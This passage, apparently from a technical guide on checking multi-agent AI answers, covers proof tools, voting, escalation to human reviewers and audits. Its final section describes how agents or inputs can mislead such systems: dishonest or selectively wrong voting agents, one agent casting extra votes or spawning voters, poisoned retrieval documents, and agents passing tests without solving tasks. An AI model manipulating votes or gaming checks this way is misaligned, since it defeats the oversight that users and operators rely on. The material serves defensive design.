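The proof attempt itself may also be the cause. *TLA-Verus* (2026) classifies 1,989 failed attempts by language models to write proofs about programs. Only 3 failed because of solver timeouts, empty replies or checker crashes. Most of the others contained mistakes such as mismatched types, references to functions that don't exist, or proof steps that the checker refuted. Giving the solver more time would have fixed almost none of these failures, but error messages could have helped the models correct their work.

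### Passing the case to another tool

A second tool can help if it supports logic that the first one lacks. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, combine SMT solvers with Lean to check the safety and stability of control systems, such as those in robots and aircraft. Their system looks for a certificate, which is a formula that guarantees the desired property if it meets certain conditions. It works as follows:

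1. GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a certificate, and a program lists the conditions to prove.
2. The program tests the conditions at thousands of sample points and discards the certificate if it finds a violation.
3. A router sends each condition either to suitable SMT solvers, with a limit of 30 seconds, or directly to Lean.
4. The solvers search for a counterexample. If none exists, the condition holds. If they find one, the certificate is wrong and the model proposes another. If they run out of time or find only an approximate counterexample, the condition remains open.
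5. Open conditions go to Lean, where the model has up to six rounds and 15 minutes to prove exactly the same statement.
6. The system accepts the certificate only if it has settled every condition. Otherwise, the model can try another certificate, up to five in 40 minutes.

In one example, a system with two coordinates starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter an unsafe disc around (2, 2). The certificate is 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. Its four conditions are that the controls stay within their permitted range, that the starting area lies inside the circle, that the unsafe disc lies outside it, and that the system always moves inward when it is on the circle. If all four hold, the system can never leave the circle and so never reaches the unsafe disc.

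The solvers proved the first three conditions. The fourth contains a cosine, which two of the four solvers don't support. A third, dReal, supports cosines but needs bounds on the coordinates, and the problem covers the whole plane. The last, cvc5, timed out after 30 seconds.

The model then proved the condition in Lean on its third attempt, after the first two failed because of a wrong name and a wrongly applied theorem. The successful proof splits the certificate's rate of change on the circle into parts. Two parts add up to at least 1, another is at least −0.7, and the part with the cosine is never negative. The total is therefore at least 0.3, so the certificate's value is rising and the system is moving inward.

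Adding bounds to the condition might also have worked. On a circle of radius 1, both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, so stating these bounds would have made dReal applicable without changing the condition's meaning.

The full system verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems. A version with only the solvers verified 57, and one with only Lean verified 60. When Cao and colleagues ran each tool separately on the 81 successful certificates, the solvers left 22 unresolved and Lean left 17. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per condition increased the number they verified only from 58 to 59.

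The solvers are still worth trying first. When they succeeded, they took 3.7 seconds per certificate on average, while Lean took almost ten minutes. Cao and colleagues calculated that always trying the solvers first and using Lean for the rest would have verified 80 of the 81 certificates, so a designer may not need a model to choose the tool.

Explaining the failure to the model also helped. The model's first Lean proof failed on 26 conditions, and Cao and colleagues compared three ways of asking for a correction under the same time limit. With only a notice that the proof had failed, the model repaired 1 of the 26. With Lean's full error output it repaired 17, and with sorted error messages and suggestions from Lean's library it repaired 21.

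### Trying to prove the opposite

A failed proof search can mean that the claim is false or that the prover is too weak. To tell the two apart, a system can search for a counterexample. SeQLean generates many small random databases and runs two SQL translations on each. If the results differ, at least one translation is wrong.

Finding no difference is much weaker evidence. Suppose one query selects people older than 18 and the other selects people aged 18 or older. Their results differ only if the database includes someone who is exactly 18 and meets the queries' other conditions, and a random database may not include such a person.

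Some counterexamples could never occur in practice, such as an order whose total differs from its price times its quantity. To exclude them, the designer can add the missing rule as an assumption and repeat the proof search. In SeQLean, the assumption becomes part of the theorem, so a reviewer can check whether the real data satisfy it.

Rózsa starts with the quickest methods and alternates between searching for proofs and searching for counterexamples, because each search is useless when the opposite answer is true. For example, the equation x∘x = x does not imply x∘y = y∘x. The counterexample is an operation that always returns its first input, which satisfies the first equation but gives 0∘1 = 0 and 1∘0 = 1. Rózsa solved 199 of 200 such problems in a competition that required a Lean proof for every answer. If both searches fail, it treats the problem as undecided.

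When a system has several candidate answers, refuting one can be as useful as proving another. If the answer with the most votes turns out to be wrong, the system can drop it and consider the runner-up.

### Splitting the claim or asking the user

Splitting a claim helps when the claim is too long for the tool or when only part of it is in doubt. In the control example, three of the four conditions were easy, so only the fourth needed Lean. But the whole claim remains as uncertain as the fourth condition, even after the other three are proved.

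*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives rules for combining such partial results. A claim is refuted if any required check refutes it, verified if all its checks hold, and partial if some checks were unavailable and the rest hold. An intermediate step can't have a better status than the steps it depends on. The final answer is exempt, because a faulty step removes one argument for the answer without showing that the answer is wrong.

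No solver can supply missing information about the user's own situation. When the result is SATISFIABLE, AWS's tool returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false. In the parental-leave example, the two scenarios differ in whether the employee has submitted form HR-101, so the chatbot can ask about the form and check the answer again.

For an ambiguous question, the tool returns the competing translations. The designer chooses what share of the translating models must agree before the tool gives a verdict. A higher threshold produces fewer but more accurate verdicts, though even when all the models agree, they may have misread the question in the same way. When the tool marks clear questions as ambiguous, AWS recommends writing better definitions instead of lowering the threshold. For example, if the rules measure service in months, the definition should specify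 that "2 years" means 24 months.

Asking the user to clarify takes their time, so it makes most sense when a short reply would settle the matter. It won't help if the question is clear and the solver ran out of time. A chatbot can also rewrite its answer and check it again, but AWS advises a limit of two to five rounds. With repeated attempts, a wrong answer may eventually pass an imperfect checker.

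### Falling back on the vote

The votes are already available, so returning to them needs no extra computation. Lin and colleagues do this whenever no proof passes. *FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses a more cautious rule. It takes a vote among the answers that have an accepted Lean proof. If no answer has one, or the winner has fewer votes than a preset minimum, it returns the winner of the ordinary vote.

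The minimum protects against faulty translations, but it also discards correct, proved answers that only a few agents gave, which is where a proof could add most to a vote. Suppose an answer with one vote has a 10% chance of being right, and the prover succeeds on half of right answers. If the prover also accepts 1% of wrong answers, a proof raises the chance to 85%, and the system should trust the proof. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers, the chance rises only to 36%, and the minimum makes sense.

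The rule raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 33.8% for a plain vote to 36.4%, a gain of 13 questions, when the answers came from the small model Mistral-7B. On 40 problems from the AMC competition, it gained one question. When Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for the translations, accuracy on MATH-500 was 33.8%, no better than the plain vote. They also compared FANS with a reward model, a model trained to score answers, using two stronger answering models. FANS raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 63.8% with DeepSeek-Math and from 80.8% to 81.8% with Qwen2.5-Math. All these models are old, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the gains shrink further as the answering model improves.

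### Giving no answer, or asking a person

Sometimes the vote isn't reliable enough to act on. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, then by the formula in the first section, the system should accept only answers with at least a 67% chance of being right. The vote in the example above met this threshold before the proof search, at 70%, but not afterwards, at 54%.

The system can then tell the user that it couldn't verify an answer. This is reasonable if the user can easily find the answer elsewhere or do without it. If someone has to make a decision anyway, escalating to a reviewer is better, as long as the reviewer has time and can find out something the tools could not. The system should tell the reviewer why the check failed and which part remains open. In the control example, the reviewer would need to examine only the fourth condition.

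### Keeping undecided cases out of the error rates

Recording an undecided case as a pass or a fail distorts the measured error rates. The invented example in the first section had 90 undecided cases out of 1,000, in which the leading answer was right 40 times and wrong 50 times. The rates depend on how the system records them:

| Undecided cases | Wrong answers among those accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Coverage |
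|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded separately | 3.1% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 80% |
| Recorded as passes | 9.5% | 28.0% | 4.0% | 89% |
| Recorded as fails | 3.1% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 89% |
| Deleted | 3.1% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 88% |

Recording missing verdicts as passes triples the share of wrong answers among those accepted. Users have no answer key in ordinary use, so they might keep relying on the 3.1% from an earlier test. Recording missing verdicts as fails more than doubles the false rejection rate, which might lead the designer to loosen the checker's standards instead of giving it more time. All three shortcuts also exaggerate coverage.

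*VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers written by language models. On one Django task, a checker written by the model Kimi K3 judged 9 of 15 cases correctly and ran out of time on the other six, five of which were wrong solutions. If timeouts counted as fails, the checker would appear to get 14 of 15 cases right. If they counted as passes, it would get 10 right and accept five wrong solutions.

Sometimes a checker reports a fail without examining the answer. On a retail task, a checker written by GPT-5.6 Sol expected structured data but received a plain user ID, so it returned "fail" for all nine correct cases before it checked any of the orders.

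Developers can make the opposite mistake with AWS's tool. If they don't mark the text to check, some interfaces skip the check without an error message, and the only sign is a usage count of zero. Even a VALID result covers only the parts of an answer that the tool translated. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the result may still be VALID if the rules don't mention fake notes.

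AWS advises treating untranslated text as a warning sign. But when its sample code combines several results into one, it ranks NO_TRANSLATIONS as less serious than VALID. An answer with one proved claim and one untranslated claim is therefore rated VALID overall. A developer who copies this code should also store the individual results, or the untranslated claim will look as if it had passed.

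## Sending cases to people, and what people catch

Escalating a case pays off only if the human reviewer is more likely than the system to get it right, and by enough to justify the reviewer's time. Suppose the system's answer is right with probability q, and a reviewer would end up with the right answer with probability h. Let a be the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of a review. Acting at once loses (1 − q)a on average, while a review loses c + (1 − h)a. The system should therefore escalate when

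h − q > c/a.

If a wrong answer costs 1,000 euros and a review costs 10, the reviewer only has to be one percentage point more accurate than the system for the review to pay for itself. If a wrong answer costs 50 euros, the reviewer has to be 20 points more accurate. When wrong answers are expensive, even a small gain in accuracy can justify a review, but the reviewer still has to be more accurate than the system.

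### Choosing which cases to escalate

Nobody knows h and q for an individual case, so systems rely on signs that are easier to observe:

| Trigger | Reason to escalate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agents disagree | At least one of them is wrong | Errors that all the agents share |
| Low confidence | The agents themselves doubt the answer | Confident errors |
| Inconclusive check | No tool has confirmed the answer | Wrong answers that a faulty check passed |
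| High stakes | A wrong answer would be expensive | Errors in ordinary cases, which can add up |

A system's stated confidence is often a weak signal of whether its answer is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. Each system had to search a patient's records, answer a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and state its confidence. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one had the higher confidence between 56% and 71% of the time, depending on the system. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, and no confidence threshold can separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones in that group.

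Even a good estimate of the risk of failure doesn't show whether help would work. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out simulated household tasks. They replayed each task up to a certain point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert helper, and quitting. When the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, typically because even the expert could no longer complete the task.

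A controller was then trained on the results of these trials to predict when handing over a task would help. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, it handed over 35% of the tasks and 45% succeeded. A rule based only on the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, and the helper was a model, not a person. But human reviewers may also be unable to help with a task the system is likely to fail. If a scanned document is illegible, the system's answer is probably wrong, but a reviewer can't read the scan either, so it would be better to ask the user for a new one.

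### Turning the agents' probabilities into a shortlist

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, propose an escalation rule for multiple-choice questions named Conformal Social Choice. It works as follows:

1. Several agents debate a question. In each round, every agent states a probability for every option.
2. The program averages the agents' probabilities for each option.
3. The program does the same for a set of labelled questions and notes the average probability that each right answer received. It sets a threshold that the desired share of these right answers reaches, such as 95%.
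4. On a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose there are 99 labelled questions and the target is 90%. The program ranks the probabilities of the 99 right answers from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If that is 0.38, three new questions might turn out like this:

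| Pooled probabilities of A, B and C | Options kept | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | A | The system acts on A |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | A and B | A person chooses between A and B |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | None | A person reviews the whole question |

This is an example of conformal prediction, which produces sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore lands in the top 90 places, and reaches the threshold, at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, but the sets then have to be larger. In papers on conformal prediction, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases that a system decides without a person.

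### How well the shortlist catches wrong agreement

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Three agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B, debated for four rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, they reached a wrong consensus on 586, and a system that acts whenever its agents agree would have acted on all of these wrong answers.

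With a target of 95%, the method kept more than one option in 81.9% of the cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer, so a person would have seen those cases. It also did this in 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where the agents agreed on the right answer. A reviewer would therefore have received about 1,575 unanimous answers, of which 480 were wrong. Of the unanimous answers not sent to the reviewer, 4.3% were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers.

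The results varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Wrong consensus flagged | Right consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| All eight fields | 81.9% | 31.9% |

In law, the agents often gave the right answer almost no probability. The program had to lower the threshold to 0.003 to include 95% of the right answers, and it kept about seven of the ten options on average. It flagged nearly every case, so the flags did little to identify wrong answers. In mathematics, the unanimous answer was right on 93% of all questions. The program could almost reach its target by keeping one option each time, so it failed to flag most of the unanimous answers that were wrong.

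Much simpler rules do about as well. Escalating every question on which no option has a pooled probability of at least 0.95 flags 79.4% of the wrong-consensus cases and 26.8% of the right ones. Two rules tuned on the labelled questions flagged about 80% of the wrong ones and 34% to 35% of the right ones. Escalating every question on which the agents disagreed before the debate would also have caught 80% of the wrong-consensus cases, but it would have sent people 1,963 questions, compared with about 1,700 under the conformal rule. A system that lets its agents debate should therefore save their first answers, because the discussion removes much of this evidence. The conformal rule's main practical advantage is that it gives the reviewer a shortlist.

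### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all questions, including those that go to a person, so it doesn't establish how often the system is right when it acts alone. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, and that the system acts alone on the 500 sets with only one option. All 50 misses could be among those 500, so 10% of the system's own decisions could be wrong even though the method met its 95% target.

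The guarantee also applies only to a debate with a fixed number of rounds. Stopping as soon as a single option remains saves time, but each round is then another chance for a wrong option to be the only one left. When Wang and colleagues let the system stop early, its answers were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time, depending on the field, but no theorem guarantees this accuracy.

Finally, the labelled questions have to resemble the ones users ask. If users start asking about a new tax law, or the developer replaces one of the models, the answers kept by the old threshold may no longer include the right one often enough. The designer then needs new labelled questions.

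### Auditing the cases where agents agree

Disagreement can't reveal an error that all agents make from the start. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read transcripts of mathematics tutoring and classify why a pupil had gone wrong. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models, but only from 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the human answer key.

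The models all tended to diagnose a gap in the pupil's understanding. In one transcript, the recording cut off before the pupil finished a division. The human raters decided there was too little information for a diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. A system that sends cases to people only when the models disagree would have accepted this answer.

To find out how common such errors are, a person has to check a random sample of the cases on which the agents agreed. If a share p of these answers is wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So if a reviewer finds no errors in 300 cases, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. One error in the 300 cases raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise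 it to 2.6%.

Small audits leave much more uncertainty about the error rate. In *QED* (2026), a model checked 214 attempted proofs and accepted 17, and mathematicians then confirmed all 17. By the same calculation, the checker's error rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as 16%. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two reviewers examined all 29 proofs that a model had flagged as wrong and a random 18 of the 371 that it had classed as correct but different from the human proof. Three of the flagged proofs turned out to be correct, so checking them all was worthwhile. But even if all 18 proofs in the random sample were sound, up to about 15% of the 371 could be faulty.

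An overall limit can also hide problems in one part of the work. If legal questions make up a tenth of the cases, a random sample of 300 includes about 30 of them. Finding no errors among those 30 only shows that the error rate on legal questions is below 9.5%. A designer who worries about legal questions should audit them separately.

A system can also use random reviews to adjust when it asks for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that scores each case by how likely help is to improve the answer. It always asks for help when the score is above a threshold, and asks with a small fixed probability when the score is below it. If this probability is 5%, each low-scoring case it checks stands for about 20, so if help improves three of the checked answers, the system can estimate that help would have improved about 60 low-scoring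 answers in all. If that is too many, it lowers the threshold. In tests on four tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system asked for help less often than the model did when it decided for itself, and missed no more of the cases where help would have mattered.

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 cases rules out error rates above 2% rather than 1%.

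### How many errors reviewers catch

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong on purpose. One group could read the whole article. Another saw three relevant passages, which a search program had selected. The third saw an explanation by a language model, which the researchers had told to justify the answer. The acceptance and accuracy rates also imply roughly how many of the wrong answers each group caught:

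| What reviewers saw | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The three groups had similar accuracy, and the differences could be due to chance. But the group with AI explanations reached its score by accepting almost every answer, which gives good accuracy when most answers are right but catches few of the wrong ones. About one in five of the answers this group accepted was wrong, compared with about one in ten in the other groups. Its members were as confident in their judgments as everyone else, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have revealed the problem.

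Passages were a good compromise here, although reviewers who saw them rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for reviewers who saw the whole article. The whole article gave the best results on answers that combined information from several parts of the text. The participants had no stake in the data, and professional reviewers may be more careful.

### Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning or its vote

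Other experiments have had conflicting results on whether explanations help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow a model's predictions more often, largely when the predictions were wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. But explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. They still followed the model more than half the time when it was wrong.

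The difference may depend on whether people can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step with the text. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the explanation could not open the article. A fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is consistent with this. Explanations did not make its participants rely too much on the model, and many participants used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. A system that shows reviewers an explanation should therefore also show them the source.

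Even attentive readers find some flaws hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers gave people chains of reasoning with inserted errors. Readers had the most trouble with omissions. When they missed an error, they trusted the model about as much as they trusted one with flawless reasoning. Giving reviewers a list of conditions that the answer must address might help, because an empty line on a list is easier to notice than a missing step in a fluent text.

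A vote count gives the reviewer even less to check than an explanation. In the LSAT experiment, showing the model's probabilities instead of only its answer left accuracy about the same, at 47.0%. A count such as "nine of nine agents agree" is similar, so it probably wouldn't help reviewers find errors either. It may also lead them to adopt the majority's answer, and then their judgment is no longer independent evidence. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down their own answer before they see the vote. This is especially important in an audit of agreed cases, which is meant to find errors that the agents share.

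### Answers beyond the reviewer's competence

Reviewers sometimes have to judge answers they could not have produced. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave secondary school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

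| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

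Guessing would have given 50%, so none of the groups did well. Palod and colleagues conclude that showing people the model's reasoning makes them accept more answers, both right and wrong. Their figures don't support this for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers but not of wrong ones. People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

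Competence mattered much more than the display. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who said they couldn't solve the problem. By the formula at the start of this section, sending a case to someone in the second group would waste money, whatever the stakes. A system should therefore match cases to reviewers by subject and let reviewers decline cases. If nobody available can judge the answer, a person can still decide whether to act without a verified one.

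### When reviewers disagree

Experts also often disagree with one another. In the tutoring study, two researchers who knew the categories well independently classified the same 100 transcripts. They disagreed on 29, and their agreement (kappa 0.588) was lower than the agreement between the models. Cohn and colleagues had deliberately included many cases that are hard to tell apart, so the disagreement rate would be lower on ordinary transcripts. The researchers took about 90 minutes to settle the 29 disputes, or three minutes per case.

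Some of these disputes have more to do with the categories than with the reviewers. A transcript may fit two descriptions equally well, or leave out what the pupil wrote on the screen. If reviewers often disagree about one type of case, rewriting the instructions, allowing more than one answer, or collecting more information may help. Treating one reviewer's verdict as the truth would hide the problem and distort any error rates the designer calculates from it.

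A second reviewer catches some of the errors the first one misses, but fewer than if the two missed errors independently. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of the errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 9%. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, the formula for false agreement from the section on shared mistakes gives 15.3%. The correlation may be even higher for people who had the same training or read the same AI explanation. Double review is most useful in audits and high-stakes cases, where an extra error matters more than the extra time.

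### When cases arrive faster than people can review them

Reviewers can fall behind even if they have enough time on average. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying lengths of time, a case takes an average of 1/(s − r) hours from arrival to the end of its review, where s is the number of cases the reviewers can finish per hour and r is the number that arrive per hour. If they can finish ten cases per hour, the average is half an hour when eight arrive per hour, one hour when nine arrive and two hours when 9.5 arrive. If more than ten arrive per hour, the backlog grows without limit.

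A small change in the escalation threshold can cause long delays, and tired or hurried reviewers will probably catch fewer errors. If the queue is too long, the system should start with the cases where review adds the most value per minute and leave the rest undecided. If it accepted the rest automatically after a deadline, a shortage of reviewers would lead to false acceptances.

### How mathematicians check AI proofs

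Mathematics has recently had such a shortage. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems, and within a day it withdrew three because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton argue that results in such numbers will overwhelm the limited attention of mathematicians, who have to read, criticize and absorb a proof before it becomes shared knowledge.

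That is a good argument against expecting people to search every proof for errors, but they don't always have to. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes a long paper proving that no three-by-three magic square (a grid of numbers whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. Earlier attempts had nearly always contained a mistake that was hard to find, so the journal's reviewer declined to look for one and asked for a formal proof in Lean. The author spent some months writing it with the help of AI coding agents. Within a day of its release, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own computers and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library also confirmed that the formal statement was correct.

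People still have to check the formal statement, and they make mistakes. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits found errors in 11 of 50 formal statements that people had already reviewed. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that making proof checking effortless does not reduce the total work of verification.

AI systems can also point reviewers to suspected mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a system named OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived. Judging one suspected mistake is much easier for an expert than searching a whole paper, but the expert will see only what the system reports. In another case,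 three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof before OSVerify found an error that broke it.

Checking drafts this way may already be improving papers by human mathematicians. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. A search for counterexamples found major errors in 5.95% of 656 preprints from before August 2026, but in only two of 137 preprints (1.46%) from August and September. Because the later count is so small, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

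Expert reviewers often ask for revisions rather than simply accepting or rejecting an answer. The organizers of the FirstProof challenge had experts grade AI proofs for ten problems. The experts judged six proofs from the system in *ProofCouncil* (2026) correct apart from minor revisions, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two. The system submitted nothing for the tenth problem because of technical failures.

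A system that records human verdicts should also record what each reviewer checked. Otherwise, a quick look will count as much as a full reconstruction of a proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026. None of the assessments had established a serious error in a main result, but some were more thorough than others, and reviewers had only partly checked several of the earlier results that the proofs depend on.

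### Evaluating the system together with its reviewers

An agent's accuracy doesn't show how reliable the system will be once people review some of its answers. Chatrath and colleagues calculate this reliability as

R = k·s + (1 − k)·h,

where k is the share of cases that the system decides alone, s is its accuracy on those cases, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. They recommend choosing the escalation threshold on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on another. The system qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence range for R meets the target.

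In the clinical audits, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a reviewer, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Fewer of Sonnet 5's cases required review because its stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. For an organization with 10,000 cases a month, that would mean 960 fewer reviews each month.

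Testing on separate cases prevented some mistakes. GLM-5.2 appeared to reach 76.2% with a review rate of only 10.9%, but it did not qualify because the lower end of its confidence interval was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, because it used just five confidence levels and none worked as a threshold.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that people get 90% of the escalated cases right, so no system in the study could exceed 90%. They also report the minimum reviewer accuracy each system would need to qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A designer should measure reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases, because they will probably do worse on these than on a random selection.

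The experiments above show how much it can matter. Suppose reviewers received the 1,575 unanimous answers that the conformal method flagged, 480 of them wrong, and performed as they did in the study by Irons and colleagues. Another 106 wrong answers would get through without a review. Exam questions and articles about animals are very different material, so this is only an illustration:

| What reviewers see | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Review time |
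|---|---|---|---|
| AI explanation | 392 | 21 | 11 hours |
| Three passages | 199 | 174 | 14 hours |
| Whole source | 232 | 100 | 20 hours |

Without any review, the system would accept all 586 wrong answers. Reviewers with AI explanations would prevent only a third of these errors, even though the trigger sent them more than four fifths of the wrong answers. Showing reviewers passages instead of the whole source would prevent another 33 wrong acceptances but cause 74 more false rejections. Ignoring the time saved, passages would be better only if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false rejection.

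## When an agent or an input is trying to mislead the system

Designers usually measure error rates on agents that are trying to answer correctly. These rates are a poor guide to how often errors will occur when someone has instructed or trained an agent to promote a wrong answer, or has planted a misleading document for the agents to find. Even without an attacker, an agent can mislead the system by passing a test without solving the task.

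Manipulation does more damage than random errors. The section on counting votes described nine voters who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and whose majority is right 90% of the time. If two of them start guessing at random, the majority is still right 84% of the time. If those two always vote for the wrong answer instead, the majority is right only 65% of the time, less often than one honest voter.

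An attacker can also choose when an agent gives a wrong answer. Suppose an agent answers 99% of the labelled test questions correctly, then answers wrongly on the one question the attacker cares about. With the logarithmic weights from the same section, its vote has a weight of 4.6, so it outvotes five agents with an accuracy of 70%, whose weights add up to 4.2.

The decision methods depend on different assumptions about the participants:

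| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Vote | Each vote comes from a separate agent, and few of the voters are dishonest |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Agents report their confidence honestly |
| Debate | Agents argue for the answer that their own work supports |
| Judge model | The more convincing answer is usually the right one |
| Checker | The solver works on the task and cannot influence the check |
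| Escalation | Wrong answers come with disagreement or low confidence |

### How few votes reverse a result

If the leading answer is m votes ahead, each voter who switches to its rival reduces the lead by two, so f switches reverse the result when 2f exceeds m. For example, two switches turn a result of 6 to 3 into 4 to 5. Each new vote added for the rival reduces the lead by only one, so reversing the same result takes four added votes, which make it 6 to 7.

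To withstand f dishonest votes, a system must accept an answer only if it leads by more than 2f votes. If two of nine votes may be dishonest, the answer must win by at least 7 to 2. But nine honest voters who are each right 70% of the time reach such a lead on only 47% of yes-or-no questions, so the system would leave the rest undecided. Rules that stop the vote early are easier to manipulate. If the system stops once an answer leads by three votes, three dishonest agents that reply first can decide the result.

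If nobody controls who may vote, one agent can easily cast extra votes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. A company that starts all its agents can count them. The danger is greater if outside agents can join, or if one agent can start others that also vote. The program that counts the votes should therefore issue the identities and accept one vote from each.

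### One poisoned source for every agent

Certified identities don't help if all the agents read the same false document. Suppose someone changes the deadline in a contract, and nine agents look it up. All nine read it correctly and vote for the wrong date. The attacker hasn't compromised any agent, and the unanimous vote makes escalation less likely.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on debates among five GPT-4o agents. An orchestrator, a model that assigns the work and writes the final answer, read their answers and evidence. In one test, three agents had databases containing fabricated documents, and two had clean databases. On one question, the three answered "Clarke" and the two answered "Clauser", which was right. A majority vote would have returned Clarke, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and chose Clauser. Across the factual questions in this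 test, the attack succeeded 74% as often against the debate as against a single agent.

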